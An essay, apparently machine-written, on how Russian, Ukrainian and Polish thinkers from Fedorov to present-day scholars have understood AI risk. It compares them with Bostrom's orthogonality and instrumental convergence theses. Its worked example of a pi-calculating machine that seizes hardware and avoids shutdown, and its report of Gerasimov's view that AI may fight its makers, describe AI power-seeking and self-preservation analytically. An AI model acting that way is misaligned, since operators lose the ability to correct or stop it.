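# How Eastern European and Post-Soviet Scholars Have Understood the Risks of Artificial Intelligence

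## The region, its sources and the English-language account of AI risk

Philosophers, engineers and novelists in Russia, Ukraine, Poland and Central Asia have written about thinking machines, human extinction and the remaking of human beings for more than a century. Some wrote before computers existed, and others now write about the language models behind chatbots. Most have published in Russian, Polish or Ukrainian, and few have taken part in the English-language debate on how to keep advanced AI under control. They do not form a school, and an Orthodox philosopher in Moscow may have little in common with a machine-learning researcher in Warsaw beyond some shared political history.

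Four dates matter in that history. The revolution of 1917 brought the Bolsheviks to power, and they made dialectical materialism, the doctrine that reality is material and develops through contradictions, the official philosophy of the Soviet state. Censorship loosened after Stalin's death in 1953, in a period known as the thaw, and cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies, went from a condemned import to a favoured science. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and Russia, Ukraine and the five Central Asian republics became separate states. Poland, which had never been part of the Soviet Union, had ended communist rule two years earlier. In February 2022 Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

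### What counts as regional scholarship

One can sort a work into the region by its language, its institution or the intellectual tradition it draws on, and the answers often differ. *Do Chatbots Dream of Androids?* (Efimov 2019) is Russian by institution. Albert Efimov wrote it for a Russian philosophy journal while he headed the robotics laboratory of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and was a postgraduate in philosophy at Moscow State University. But the paper can be read in English, and it opens by tracing the idea of machines modelled on the body back to Protagoras and Socrates, citing the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Stanisław Lem, the Polish novelist and essayist, came from Lwów, now Lviv in Ukraine. He wrote in Polish and took many of his ideas from British and American cybernetics.

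Emigrants are the hardest case, and there are many of them. Ding (2026), in *Frontlines and faultlines*, tracked Russian and Ukrainian scholars through the affiliations on their publications from 2000 to 2023, and counted them as having left if their papers since 2014 list only foreign addresses. By that rule, more than 5,500 scholars left Russia and published abroad in 2023 alone, and more than 1,600 left Ukraine. The rule suits a count of national capacity but works badly for the history of ideas, since a philosopher trained in Kharkiv keeps that training after moving to Germany. Birthplace can also mislead. An engineer born in Moscow who learned the whole vocabulary of AI safety in California, and uses it unaltered, has no other relevant connection to the region. It seems best to include a writer on any of these grounds and keep track of which one applied, because an article by a Russian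 bank's employee may owe nothing to Russian philosophy.

### Why little of it is read abroad

Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019) offered "global perspectives" in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics*, covering Australia, China, Europe, India and the United States. They said they chose these places because they were familiar with them, and they listed Russia, Africa, Latin America and the Middle East as gaps. They did not mention Central Asia among the gaps. Their European chapter covers the EU, the Council of Europe, Germany, Austria and the United Kingdom, but has no entry for Poland or Ukraine. Russia appears as a state, for instance as one of the governments that blocked formal talks on autonomous weapons in 2018, but the paper does not report any Russian author's views on AI.

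Later surveys covered more of the world but were limited by language. Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues gathered 200 sets of AI guidelines from 37 countries to look beyond North America and Europe. According to Architecture & Governance's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus Over the Ethical Use of AI*, the documents had to be available in English, Portuguese, French, German or Spanish, so a Kazakh or Ukrainian text could be included only in translation. The team acknowledged this bias in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

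Academic reviews select their sources more narrowly. For their study of the assumptions behind AI extinction scenarios, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched Scopus and Web of Science, the two main commercial indexes of research, and kept only papers in English. The search returned 233 items, of which they kept 81. They discuss Alexey Turchin, a Russian writer on catastrophic risk who publishes in English, but their criteria would have excluded a Russian-language article on the same subject, however rigorous.

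Access to the Russian Science Citation Index, a selection of Russian journals, through Web of Science then ended on 1 May 2022, according to the University of Edinburgh Library. Clarivate, which runs Web of Science, also closed its Russian office and stopped evaluating new journals from Russia and Belarus, Research Professional News reported. Foreign research also became harder to read in Russia. That spring, the large scientific publishers announced that they were suspending sales to Russian institutions. The next day, Alexey Khokhlov, a vice-president of the Russian Academy of Sciences, told TASS, the state news agency, that he expected Russian researchers to lose legal access to 97% of scientific information.

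Russia's own science ministry suspended participation in international conferences and stopped using publication in Western-indexed journals to assess researchers. The minister, Valery Falkov, insisted that this was not a ban on publishing abroad, and Interfax quoted him as wanting Russia to "remain on the frontier of global science", but researchers were no longer rewarded for publishing in those journals. The government later drew up a "white list" of approved journals for its own assessments.

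This isolation has been only partial. In *Black mark in the "white list"* (2024), T-invariant, an outlet that covers Russian science, reported that foreign journals had, with rare exceptions, continued to accept papers from Russia. *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* (2023) notes that these papers are often behind paywalls because sanctions prevent their authors from paying open-access fees. Ding found that among scholars who stayed in Russia, the share of international collaborations with Western and Northern Europe fell from 41% in 2013 to 35% in 2021 and 30% in 2023. More than half of that decline came before the invasion. Over the same decade, the share with East and Southeast Asia, chiefly China, rose from 5% to 13%, and the share with West and Central Asia rose from 2% to 7%. Among Ukrainian scholars who stayed at home, the share with Western and Northern Europe rose from 19% in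 2021 to 31% in 2023.

Other counts are also mixed. For the countries that joined the EU from 2004 onward, *Bilateral and multilateral international scientific collaboration of EU member states* (2026) shows two-country work with Russia rising to twice the expected level in one database and falling slightly in another. For nine older members, *Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010-2024* (2026) shows the rate of multi-country collaboration with Russia in the social sciences and humanities, the fields closest to philosophy, rising from 2.9% to 3.2% between 2021 and 2024, with wide margins of error. The war made an old neglect worse, but it cannot explain a gap that Daly and colleagues recorded in 2019. Language probably explains more of the neglect than the war does.

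Formal representation has since improved, but unevenly. The UN's new scientific panel on AI has 40 members, and UN India's list of them includes Andrei Neznamov of Russia and Piotr Sankowski of Poland. Ukraine abstained in the vote to appoint the panel. According to UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, Ukraine's delegate voiced "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee's links to state institutions.

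All this limits what anyone can conclude from sources that are indexed or readable in English. Translated classics and authors who write in English are easier to find than a conference volume in Uzbek. Ding warns that even OpenAlex, an open index with wider coverage of non-English work, may undercount scholars who publish in regional venues. English-language books on the region also lean towards culture. *Imagining AI*, a collection from 2023, has chapters on Lem, on robots in Soviet science fiction and on a century of Russian images of intelligent machines. These chapters are better evidence of what people imagined than of what philosophers argued. If a search of this material finds no Kazakh paper on human extinction, that is weak evidence that none exists.

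### The English-language account

Eastern European and post-Soviet ideas about AI risk invite comparison with English-language work, which developed largely around British and American institutes. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, say its formal phase began in the 2000s. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument about AI risk to a wide audience.

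The central term in the English-language account is alignment, which refers both to the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend and to the research on that problem. Burden and colleagues call a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, but their definition doesn't specify whether that entity is a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so a catastrophe with survivors can qualify.

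Much of the argument rests on two theses, which Bostrom (2012) put in their standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so the thesis is narrower than it sounds. It rules out the inference that a sufficiently intelligent mind must therefore become wise or kind. It is compatible with objective moral truths, since a machine might plan superbly and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. It also does not imply that engineers could easily install a goal of their choosing.

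The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, because some means raise the chance of achieving almost any goal. Bostrom lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's current goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

He illustrates the danger with a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Orthogonality allows such a machine to be extremely capable. Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose it calculates a trillion digits a year on its present hardware and its operators plan to switch it off in ten years. Cooperation then yields ten trillion digits. Suppose it could instead try to seize a thousand times as much hardware, with a one in ten chance of success over the same ten years and immediate shutdown if it fails. The expected yield is

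0.1 × 1,000 × 10 trillion = 1,000 trillion digits,

a hundred times the yield from cooperation. A machine that maximises expected digits makes the attempt. Hatred of people appears nowhere in the calculation; they matter only as the ones who can switch the machine off and as the holders of hardware. If the chance of success were one in a hundred thousand, the same machine would cooperate, and its good behaviour would tell the operators nothing about what it would do once the odds improved.

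A modest goal does not remove the problem. In Bostrom's example, a machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recount them, as long as recounting carried no penalty and each recount made success slightly more certain.

### Disputes within the account

The two theses do not by themselves imply a catastrophe. The classic argument, as Burden and colleagues reconstruct it, also assumes that AI progress comes in a sudden jump and that this jump produces a single general, goal-directed system able to dominate the rest of the world. Researchers inside the field have disputed each of these premises. Paul Christiano argued that slightly worse versions of a new technology usually come before it. Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI might take the form of many bounded services rather than a single agent. Burden and colleagues judge that the case for concern remains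 plausible despite these objections.

Ben Garfinkel's objection to instrumental convergence is harder to answer. He observed that most possible arrangements of an aeroplane's windows leave at least one open, yet aeroplanes fly with their windows shut because designers choose the arrangement. Similarly, the fact that most possible minds would seek power shows little about the minds people will build. How reassuring this is depends on how well developers can select for what they want, and on whether a capable system could hide its aims during that selection.

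Philosophers have since questioned the reasoning behind the thesis. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but notes that ranking an agent's options by power often requires knowing something about its goals. He concludes that the thesis has more predictive value for agents with a real chance of gaining near-absolute power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, goes further and argues that none of the leading defences establishes a version of the thesis strong enough to support the conclusion about existential risk. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats the thesis as conditional and tests it on versions of the language model OLMo-3 saved during training. A second model scores OLMo-3's answers on six kinds of task for signs of convergent reasoning.

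*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) opposes the orthogonality thesis. It dismisses paperclip scenarios as highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. This partly answers Bostrom, but he claims only that a superintelligence devoted to making paperclips is possible. Facts about how values evolved cannot refute that claim, though they may bear on how likely anyone is to build one.

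Other critics reject the framing altogether. Bareis and colleagues complain that the papers they reviewed treat AI as a free-standing agent and ignore the chips, money and politics on which it depends. They also object to the influence of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. A common charge in the press is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this the Distraction Argument. Official assessments cover a wider range of risks than either camp. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) place loss of control in a chapter on malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability, and cover criminal misuse, cyberattacks and the labour market in other chapters. An idea from Moscow or Kraków may therefore contradict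 Bostrom and still match the views of many of his English-speaking critics.

### Transhumanism and posthumanism

Writing from the region often uses the terms "transhumanism" and "posthumanism". Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to exceed human biological limits, for example by extending life or moving a mind into a machine. It keeps humans at the centre because they choose the improvements and enjoy them. Posthumanism is the philosophical view that humans have no central or fixed place among living things and machines. Posthumanists do not necessarily want to enhance anyone, and may see the wish to live for ever as another example of human self-importance.

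Transhumanists and posthumanists both use the word "posthuman", but transhumanists mean an improved successor to present-day people, while posthumanists mean a way of thinking that no longer takes "the human" as its standard. "Cosmism" also has two meanings. The critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres use the acronym TESCREAL, cited by Bareis and colleagues, for seven ideologies that they see behind talk of existential risk, including transhumanism and cosmism. The cosmism in that list is chiefly a programme that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published in English in 2010. Russian cosmism is a late Soviet label for much earlier thinkers, who held that humanity should regulate nature, overcome death and settle space.

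## The cosmist duty to direct evolution and defeat death

Historians usually put Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903) first among the Russian cosmists. He was the illegitimate son of a prince and worked for 25 years as a librarian in Moscow. Dostoevsky and Tolstoy admired him. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nikolai Fedorovich Fedorov*, his works appeared only after his death, from a publisher who gave them away. His central proposal, which he called the common task, was that the living should use science to bring everyone who has ever died back to bodily life.

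### Fedorov's argument

The proposal is extravagant, but Fedorov reached it by steps, and one can accept the first few and stop there.

Fedorov started from the claim that nature kills people without purpose. Chepurin and Dubilet (2023), in *Out of the Cemetery of the Earth, a Resurrective Commons*, trace this to the droughts and famines of 1876–1880 and 1889–1891, which led him to call for the study of nature as a "death-bearing force". Martynova (2024), in *Nikolay Fyodorov's Attempt to Link Aristotelian and Kantian Natural Teleology*, contrasts him with Aristotle and Kant, who asked what entitles us to describe living things as if they had purposes. Fedorov answered that a body that sickens and dies does not yet deserve this description, and that people would have to improve it until it did. Martynova sees modern parallels in digital sensors that detect hidden disease and in research into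 reversing ageing.

People are part of nature, so when they learn to prevent a drought or a disease, nature has in effect acquired the means to correct itself. In a passage that Chepurin and Dubilet quote, Fedorov wrote that the task was "created in us by nature itself, coming into consciousness through us". He called this correction "regulation" and used the term broadly. In *Uncommon Tasks*, an essay on cosmism and longtermism in The Latecomer, Jonathan Ratcliffe mentions energy towers in the Pamir mountains to control the weather and a scheme for piloting the Earth through space.

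Fedorov believed that anyone who could correct nature is responsible for what they leave uncorrected. In his main work, *Вопрос о братстве, или родстве* ("The Question of Brotherhood, or Kinship"), he attacked scholars who think their job is to identify diseases and not to cure them. He wrote that only scholars could contemplate universal suffering and death without torment, because their position obliges them to have a mind but no heart or will. He didn't accept ignorance as an excuse either, since whoever sides with ignorance opposes turning nature's blind force into one governed by rational will.

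Up to this point Fedorov had argued for medicine, irrigation and weather control. He based his case for resurrection on a debt. Everyone received life from their parents, who received it from their own parents, so the debt runs back to the first human beings. He thought that only life could repay it. Honouring the dead or building on their work would not be enough, because a person one loves, unlike a citizen or a comrade, cannot be replaced. Since all people descend from common ancestors, they all share the debt, and he thought they had divided into hostile nations and classes because they had forgotten it.

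Fedorov was an Orthodox Christian, but he believed people should raise the dead themselves rather than leave it to God. In a thesis on him, Medzibrodszky explains that Russian distinguishes *voskresenie*, a passive rising from the dead, from *voskreshenie*, the act of raising them, which is what Fedorov meant. In the philosopher Dobieszewski's reading, Fedorov thought that people who merely prayed and waited had accepted death, which he considered contrary to Christianity. He also thought that people argue much less about duties than about dogmas, so believers and doubters could work together if they treated resurrection as a commandment.

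The weak point in Fedorov's argument is the claim that the living owe a debt to the dead. People cannot be obliged to do the impossible, and Fedorov never described the machinery that would raise the dead. He could reply that humanity will not know whether resurrection is possible until it tries, but that would justify only a research programme, not his demand that every other aim give way. It is also unclear why life should count as a loan, since parents do not usually expect repayment. Stepanova objects that the common task replaces the individual with an average "son of men" and eliminates liberty. These objections do not affect the duty to prevent avoidable deaths, which depends only on the earlier steps of the argument.

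### Vernadsky and Tsiolkovsky

Vladimir Vernadsky (1863–1945), a geochemist and the first president of the Ukrainian Academy of Sciences, also thought that human reason was becoming a planetary power, but he had no programme for resurrecting the dead. He held that living things had altered the Earth's rocks, seas and air over billions of years, and that science was now doing the same. He adopted the word noosphere, which the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin also used, for the stage at which human thought begins to reshape the Earth's living layer. He also saw a direction in evolution, an idea that Tumarkina (2023), in *The Evolution of Death and Immortality Ideas from Russian Cosmism to Synergy*, traces to the American scientist James Dwight Dana, who had noticed that animals' nervous systems, particularly their brains, tend to improve over time.

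In a passage that Gerasimov (2026) quotes in *Artificial intelligence and the noosphere*, Vernadsky wrote that scientific thought creates the noosphere "with the character of a spontaneous process". His noosphere is therefore not quite a moral ideal. If the noosphere is forming as mountains form, nobody has a duty to bring it about. He also didn't assume that the outcome would be good. In 1922 he predicted that people would soon possess atomic energy, and asked whether they would use it for good or for self-destruction.

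Konstantin Tsiolkovsky (1857–1935), a provincial schoolteacher who worked out much of the theory of rocket flight, had a moral ideal that rested on peculiar physics. In *The Monism of the Universe* (1925) he argued that every atom can feel, faintly in a stone and vividly in a brain. He believed that atoms do not die, and that one that leaves a dead animal notices nothing, perhaps for millions of years, until it becomes part of another living body. Tumarkina therefore writes that he denied death altogether.

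It follows that an atom's welfare depends on the kind of body it is in. If the universe held only healthy and intelligent beings, every atom could expect a good life. A creature in pain is a bad place for an atom, and killing the creature painlessly ends the pain with no loss to the atom, which will wake somewhere better. Tsiolkovsky applied this to people as well as animals. He wanted controlled selection of the fittest and artificial reproduction, and the historian Michael Hagemeister, whom The Latecomer quotes, adds "the liquidation of all inferior beings". Ratcliffe takes this to mean extermination on a huge scale. Part of the programme is eugenics through control over who has children, which does not involve killing, but nothing in the reasoning rules out painless killing.

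This is a hard case because Tsiolkovsky's aim, a universe without suffering, sounds kind, and he reached his conclusion by following it consistently. His mistake was to count atoms instead of people. An atom carries no memories or attachments from one body to the next, so the person who dies does not live on in another. English-language writers on AI worry that a machine with the goal of minimising suffering might remove everyone capable of suffering, and Tsiolkovsky's own reasoning came close to that result without involving a machine.

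### A label from later

Fedorov wanted to resurrect every individual, while Tsiolkovsky thought individuals were temporary arrangements of atoms. Fedorov had guided the young Tsiolkovsky's reading at the library in Moscow, but Tsiolkovsky claimed that they had never talked about space travel.

Later editors did much to group these thinkers into one movement. In 1982 Svetlana Semenova (1941–2014) edited the first Soviet collection of Fedorov's works, which was also the first to reach a mass readership. Earlier editions had run to a few hundred copies. Filosofia's encyclopedia entry *Semenova, Svetlana* describes how she combined very different writers into a system she called active evolution, in which humanity directs evolution by reason and moral sense. She thus turned the process Vernadsky had described into a duty. *Russian Cosmism in the ideas and the people*, by her daughter Gacheva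 (2019), also presents Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky, Vernadsky and the biophysicist Alexander Chizhevsky as part of a single, original Russian movement.

Boris Groys, who edited an English anthology of the cosmists, disagrees. According to an interview article in Big Think, he thinks cosmism never had a unified doctrine. He contrasts Fedorov with the anarchist poet Alexander Svyatogor, who wanted to knead spirit and matter into an entirely new cosmos. Critics called Svyatogor's group, the "Creatorium", a crematorium, and he agreed that much would have to burn. Groys's view is more convincing. The cosmists do share a refusal to submit to nature, but Semenova's criterion is too broad to define a Russian movement, since it also let her draw on Teilhard, the French philosopher Henri Bergson and the Indian philosopher Sri Aurobindo.

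The label has kept spreading. In Russia, the Izborsky Club, a circle of conservative intellectuals, has used it for political purposes. In America, Genovese's *The Enchanted Biopolitics of Dark Cosmism* applies it to Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos because they pursue long life and space settlement. Genovese disclaims any direct connection between them and Fedorov, yet also writes that Fedorov's ideas motivate much of today's technological capitalism, which similar aims alone do not establish. His best example shows a difference instead. The Bolshevik Alexander Bogdanov tried exchanging blood between young and old as an act of comradeship, whereas the American company Ambrosia sold infusions of young blood for $8,000 to $12,000.

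The "cosmism" in Gebru and Torres's acronym TESCREAL causes more confusion, because it refers to Goertzel's programme. In *A Cosmist Manifesto*, Goertzel looks forward to sentient AI, uploaded minds and travel among the stars. He borrowed the word "cosmism" from the Russians, and he also envisages resurrecting the dead by "copying them to the future", but as one of many marvels to come and not as the repayment of a debt. Refuting Goertzel therefore does not refute Fedorov, and someone who admires Fedorov need not want to build a superintelligence.

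### Ilyenkov and the end of thinking matter

The Soviet philosopher Evald Ilyenkov (1924–1979) gave reason a cosmic task that would have appalled Fedorov. He never published his early essay "Cosmology of the Spirit", but he read it aloud to visitors in his flat for decades. Filosofia's *Ilyenkov, Evald* lists Fedorov, Tsiolkovsky and Friedrich Engels's *Dialectics of Nature* among the essay's influences.

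Dialectical materialists held that thinking cannot exist without matter. Ilyenkov added that matter cannot exist without thinking, and so had to explain why matter depends on thinking. He based his explanation on thermodynamics. Energy tends to spread out evenly, and once it has done so completely, nothing further can happen, a state physicists call heat death. Ilyenkov proposed that thinking beings prevent this. After reaching the height of communism, humanity would deliberately destroy itself, releasing enough energy to start a new cosmic cycle in which matter would again give rise to thought.

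On Ilyenkov's account, whether extinction is bad depends on when it happens and what it achieves. A nuclear war in the 1950s would have wiped out thinking beings before they could do their work, whereas the final sacrifice would complete it. Most English-language writers on existential risk also accept that humanity will end some day, and they object chiefly to losing the future it could have had. They value that future mostly for the lives people would live, but Ilyenkov also gave humanity a function to perform for the universe.

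It is hard to see from the essay why even an early human extinction would matter much. Ilyenkov thought that matter becomes conscious in different parts of the universe. If thinking beings are bound to arise and some are bound to restart the cosmos, the cycle will continue whether or not humanity survives long enough to help. If this is not bound to happen, his claim that matter cannot exist without thinking looks false. So either humanity's role is not necessary or there is no guarantee that it has one. Modern cosmology also gives no reason to think that any civilisation could restart the cosmos.

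Commentators disagree about how literally to take the sacrifice Ilyenkov describes. Vivaldi reads it as reason repaying its debt to Mother Nature. Fedorov also describes a debt, but one owed to the dead rather than to matter. Groys calls the sacrifice a revival of Aztec religion. Penzin sees it as an exercise in communist subjectivity, which would make it a test of how far solidarity could go rather than a plan. Ilyenkov put the event so far in the future that it justifies no action today, but his argument shows that a humane philosopher could persuade himself that universal death would be an achievement.

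### The dead and the unborn

Longtermism is the nearest English-language counterpart to these ideas, and Ratcliffe compares it directly with Fedorov's thought. Longtermists start from the number of people who may yet live, whereas Fedorov started from those who had already lived and distrusted anyone who put the future first. Ratcliffe quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's view that doubling either the lifespan or the size of a civilisation makes it "twice as good". Fedorov called progress "generational egoism" because he thought each generation judged its parents and treated their deaths as necessary for its own comfort. He wrote that progress "is true hell" and that the truly human task was to lead its victims out.

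Some rough numbers show how far apart the two views are. About 117 billion people have ever lived, according to an estimate that Ratcliffe cites, and roughly 109 billion of them are dead. Suppose humanity could last another million years with 100 million births a year. That makes 100 trillion future people. An action that lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then add, in expectation,

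0.01 × 100 trillion = 1 trillion lives,

about nine times the number of the dead. A longtermist who simply counts lives would choose this small reduction in risk over the certain resurrection of everyone who has ever died. Fedorov would reject the exchange, because paying a stranger does not settle a debt to one's father. He did not even want the 100 trillion. He wrote that universal resurrection should take the place of unconscious, involuntary birth, so his final population would consist of those who had already lived, made immortal, with no further generations.

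Both sides nevertheless want to prevent extinction. Longtermists regret that future people would never exist. For Fedorov, extinction would leave nobody to carry out the common task, so human effort could never redeem earlier deaths. He also argued in religious terms that if people failed to unite, God might still raise the dead, but would save only an elect and condemn the rest to eternal punishment. Fedorov thought that how history ends depends on what people do and that they can fail permanently, much as longtermists think about existential risk.

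MacAskill and Fedorov also disagree about how quickly to act. MacAskill fears value lock-in, in which one set of values persists for an extremely long time after some event, and he puts the chance of it this century above 10%. He mentions that AI or the immortality of a powerful elite could cause it. He proposes a "long reflection", possibly lasting centuries, before humanity takes irreversible steps such as spreading to other stars. Fedorov wanted to start at once, with a single goal for everyone. Ratcliffe suspects that MacAskill would see the common task as just the kind of idea to avoid locking in, and this seems right, since Fedorov allowed nobody to opt out. But Fedorov's plan was more equal than most plans for immortality, because he insisted that everyone, good or wicked, should have it.

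### What present-day writers infer about AI

None of these thinkers wrote about AI in its modern form, so any lesson about it drawn from their work is an inference. All such inferences from Fedorov face an obstacle, because he divided the world into blind force, which kills, and rational will, which saves. The orthogonality thesis describes a machine that fits neither category, since it plans superbly for a goal that is worthless or deadly to people. Fedorov's remarks on human reason are easier to apply. He complained that science had become a servant of trade, and that people who pursue progress make themselves tools of nature's blind force. By that standard, companies racing each other to build AI would be another blind force, however clever their engineers. This is a fair extension of his views, but it only gives a reason to distrust the race and doesn't explain how to control the machine.

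Semenova saw computing as a stage on the way to resurrection, because bringing back a whole person would require enormous quantities of information. This is a reasonable claim about data storage, but it does not imply that a digital copy of a dead person would satisfy Fedorov. He mocked scholars who rebuild the past only in thought, calling their work an imaginary resurrection and their museums cemeteries, and he would probably have said the same of a chatbot trained on a dead relative's letters. Projects such as Russia's 2045 Initiative, which aims to move minds into artificial bodies, are closer to what he wanted.

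Tumarkina, who works at Moscow State University, draws a warning from cosmism: immortality would be "senseless and dangerous" for people as they are now, who still kill. In Tumarkina's view, the digital technology that might help to bring it about should serve moral and spiritual development. Tumarkina wants people to become virtuous before they become immortal, which is hard to reconcile with Fedorov. On Martynova's reading, he thought people could not become virtuous until they had brought nature under control, because hunger and death set them against each other.

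Grigory Gerasimov, a historian who advises a museum of weapons in Tula, draws the most ambitious inference. His article appeared in the first 2026 issue of *Noospheric Studies*, a journal that Ivanovo State University founded in 2003 and that has Gacheva on its editorial board. He argues that AI may succeed humanity as the subject of history, meaning the one who makes it. It would have to match human cognition, generate its own meanings and set its own goals. He judged that AI had not yet fully met any of these conditions, though this assessment may soon be out of date. To act on a historical scale, AI would also need to maintain its own energy supply and infrastructure. He adds that machines could then carry reason to other stars, since they can work in a vacuum and under radiation that would kill people.

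Vernadsky supports only part of this. If scientific thought is a geological force, a geologist measuring its effects need not care whether a person or a machine did the thinking, so AI belongs in the noosphere. But Gerasimov himself says that in both Vernadsky's and Teilhard's accounts AI remains a product of human reason. To argue that AI can succeed humanity, he adds his own philosophy of history, which holds that ideas drive events and that any being able to create and carry out new ideas can take over. Someone who rejects that philosophy can accept everything in Vernadsky and still see AI as a tool. Even if AI did succeed humanity, the continuation of the noosphere would not be enough to make that good.

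Gerasimov does not think it would go smoothly. He writes that AI has learned its history from people, and that this history is one of struggle and domination, so conflict with humanity already works in AI like an instinct. Bostrom's machine that calculates pi, by contrast, would resist its operators without having learned to do so from people. But the human record also contains treaties, medicine and much moral argument, and Gerasimov offers no test of which parts a model absorbs. It is also hard to see how a system that cannot yet set its own goals could already be disposed to fight its makers.

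In the same issue, Dmitry Smirnov, chief editor of the journal, which is devoted to Vernadsky's idea, takes nearly the opposite view of the purpose of reason. He writes in an editorial about university teachers that AI pushes people to speed up. He values natural reason mainly as a means of braking, whereas Fedorov wanted reason to steer the planet. Smirnov adapts a Russian proverb about work and play to give most of the time to human reason and an hour to artificial intelligence. He also cites the Soviet mathematician Nikita Moiseev to warn that societies which skip a stage of development risk catastrophe.

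## The Soviet view that machines do not think but can help to govern

The cosmists expected human reason to take charge of nature. Soviet scientists who worked on computers after the Second World War also thought highly of human reason, but most of them denied that machines could reason. In 1986 Germogen Pospelov, a retired air force general, urged the Academy of Sciences to set up a council on artificial intelligence, while telling its members that artificial intelligence, taken literally, "does not exist and will not exist". *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* (Kirtchik, 2023) uses the Academy's archives to show that this was the usual position. In this view, computers could not think, but the state needed them to help run an economy it was trying to plan in full.

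### How cybernetics became respectable

In the early 1950s, Soviet philosophy journals and popular magazines attacked cybernetics as a "bourgeois pseudoscience", as part of a campaign against American influence that also targeted genetics and linguistics. The attack did not slow computer development, which the state and the military treated as a priority. After Stalin's death, scientists began to argue that cybernetics was compatible with Marxism. In 1959 the Academy of Sciences founded a council for cybernetics under Aksel Berg, a radio engineer and admiral, and in 1961 the Communist Party endorsed cybernetics as a tool for building socialism.

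Kirtchik found that most enthusiasts for cybernetics, like orthodox Marxists, rejected the idea of thinking machines, so fear of the censor cannot fully explain the rejection. She points to older sources, such as the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that a child's mind develops through activity with other people. His theory, formulated before the war, still dominated Soviet psychology in the 1960s.

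Those who denied that machines could think relied on two arguments. The first was that a computer only calculates, rearranging patterns that people have put into it, whereas a scientist or composer creates something new. Germogen Pospelov applied this to chess in 1985, writing that a tournament with a computer is really a tournament between programmers. The second argument was that thinking is social. People think because they grow up among others and adopt the language, tools and habits of earlier generations, so a device that copied the workings of a single brain would leave out most of what makes thought possible.

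The argument from creation has become less convincing. Chess programs beat the people who write them, and AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians could not, so it is hard to argue that the programmer had already thought of every move or proof. The social argument holds up better because it is about where thinking comes from, which no machine's performance can settle.

### Dneprov's stadium

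Anatoly Dneprov was the pen name of a physicist and former military intelligence officer born in what is now Dnipro in Ukraine. In *The Game*, Dneprov (1961) imagined a congress of 1,400 young mathematicians. A Professor Zarubin invites them to a stadium one Sunday, seats them in blocks and gives them rules for receiving binary numbers, doing a little arithmetic and passing on the result. The narrator must cut each number to its first four digits and repeat them to the person in front, a student from Saratov. By the third hour the narrator has handled at least seventy numbers. The student gets dizzy and slips away before the end.

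The next day Zarubin explains that they had imitated a Soviet computer, the Ural. The Georgians had served as its memory, the Ukrainians had held the rules of grammar and the Russians the dictionary. Together they had translated a sentence from Portuguese, which none of them knew. In their translation, people achieve the greatest goals through small but continuous "ekkedt". The last word should have been "effort", and the narrator realises that the student's departure caused the error. Zarubin concludes that if thinking people had no idea what they were doing as parts of the machine, nobody can seriously claim that a machine made of valves and magnets thinks.

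A delegate called Golovin objects that nobody ever said a single neuron has thoughts, and that many neurons produce a thought together. Zarubin replies that, if so, the air above the stadium must have been full of "machine superthoughts" that no participant could grasp.

The American philosopher John Searle published a similar argument in 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions. By following the book, he returns answers that satisfy Chinese speakers outside, but he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Dneprov's version remains largely unknown, according to the conference paper *John Searle's Chinese Room, and Its Predecessor, a Short Story "The Game"*.

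Searle's version is stronger because it has an answer to Golovin's objection, now known as the systems reply, which holds that the whole room might understand Chinese even if the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. There would then be no larger system to understand Chinese, and the man still wouldn't know any. Dneprov could not give this answer because he had spread the work over 1,400 people. Zarubin only ridicules the idea of a joint thought, and his reasoning would also imply that Portuguese people do not understand Portuguese, since none of their neurons does.

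Both stories also picture a much simpler process than the one they are meant to discredit. Stanisław Lem made this complaint about thought experiments of the kind, as Picha (2021) explains in *The Gramophone*. Dneprov gives enough detail to put a figure on it. If everyone in the stadium handled seventy numbers in three hours, the human computer performed

1,400 × 70 ÷ 10,800 seconds ≈ 9 steps a second.

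A language model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion steps of arithmetic to produce a word or part of a word. The students in the stadium would need about 700 years to do the same arithmetic. An intuition about what they did in four hours is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't understand anything, though the difference in scale doesn't prove that it does.

### Ilyenkov's argument

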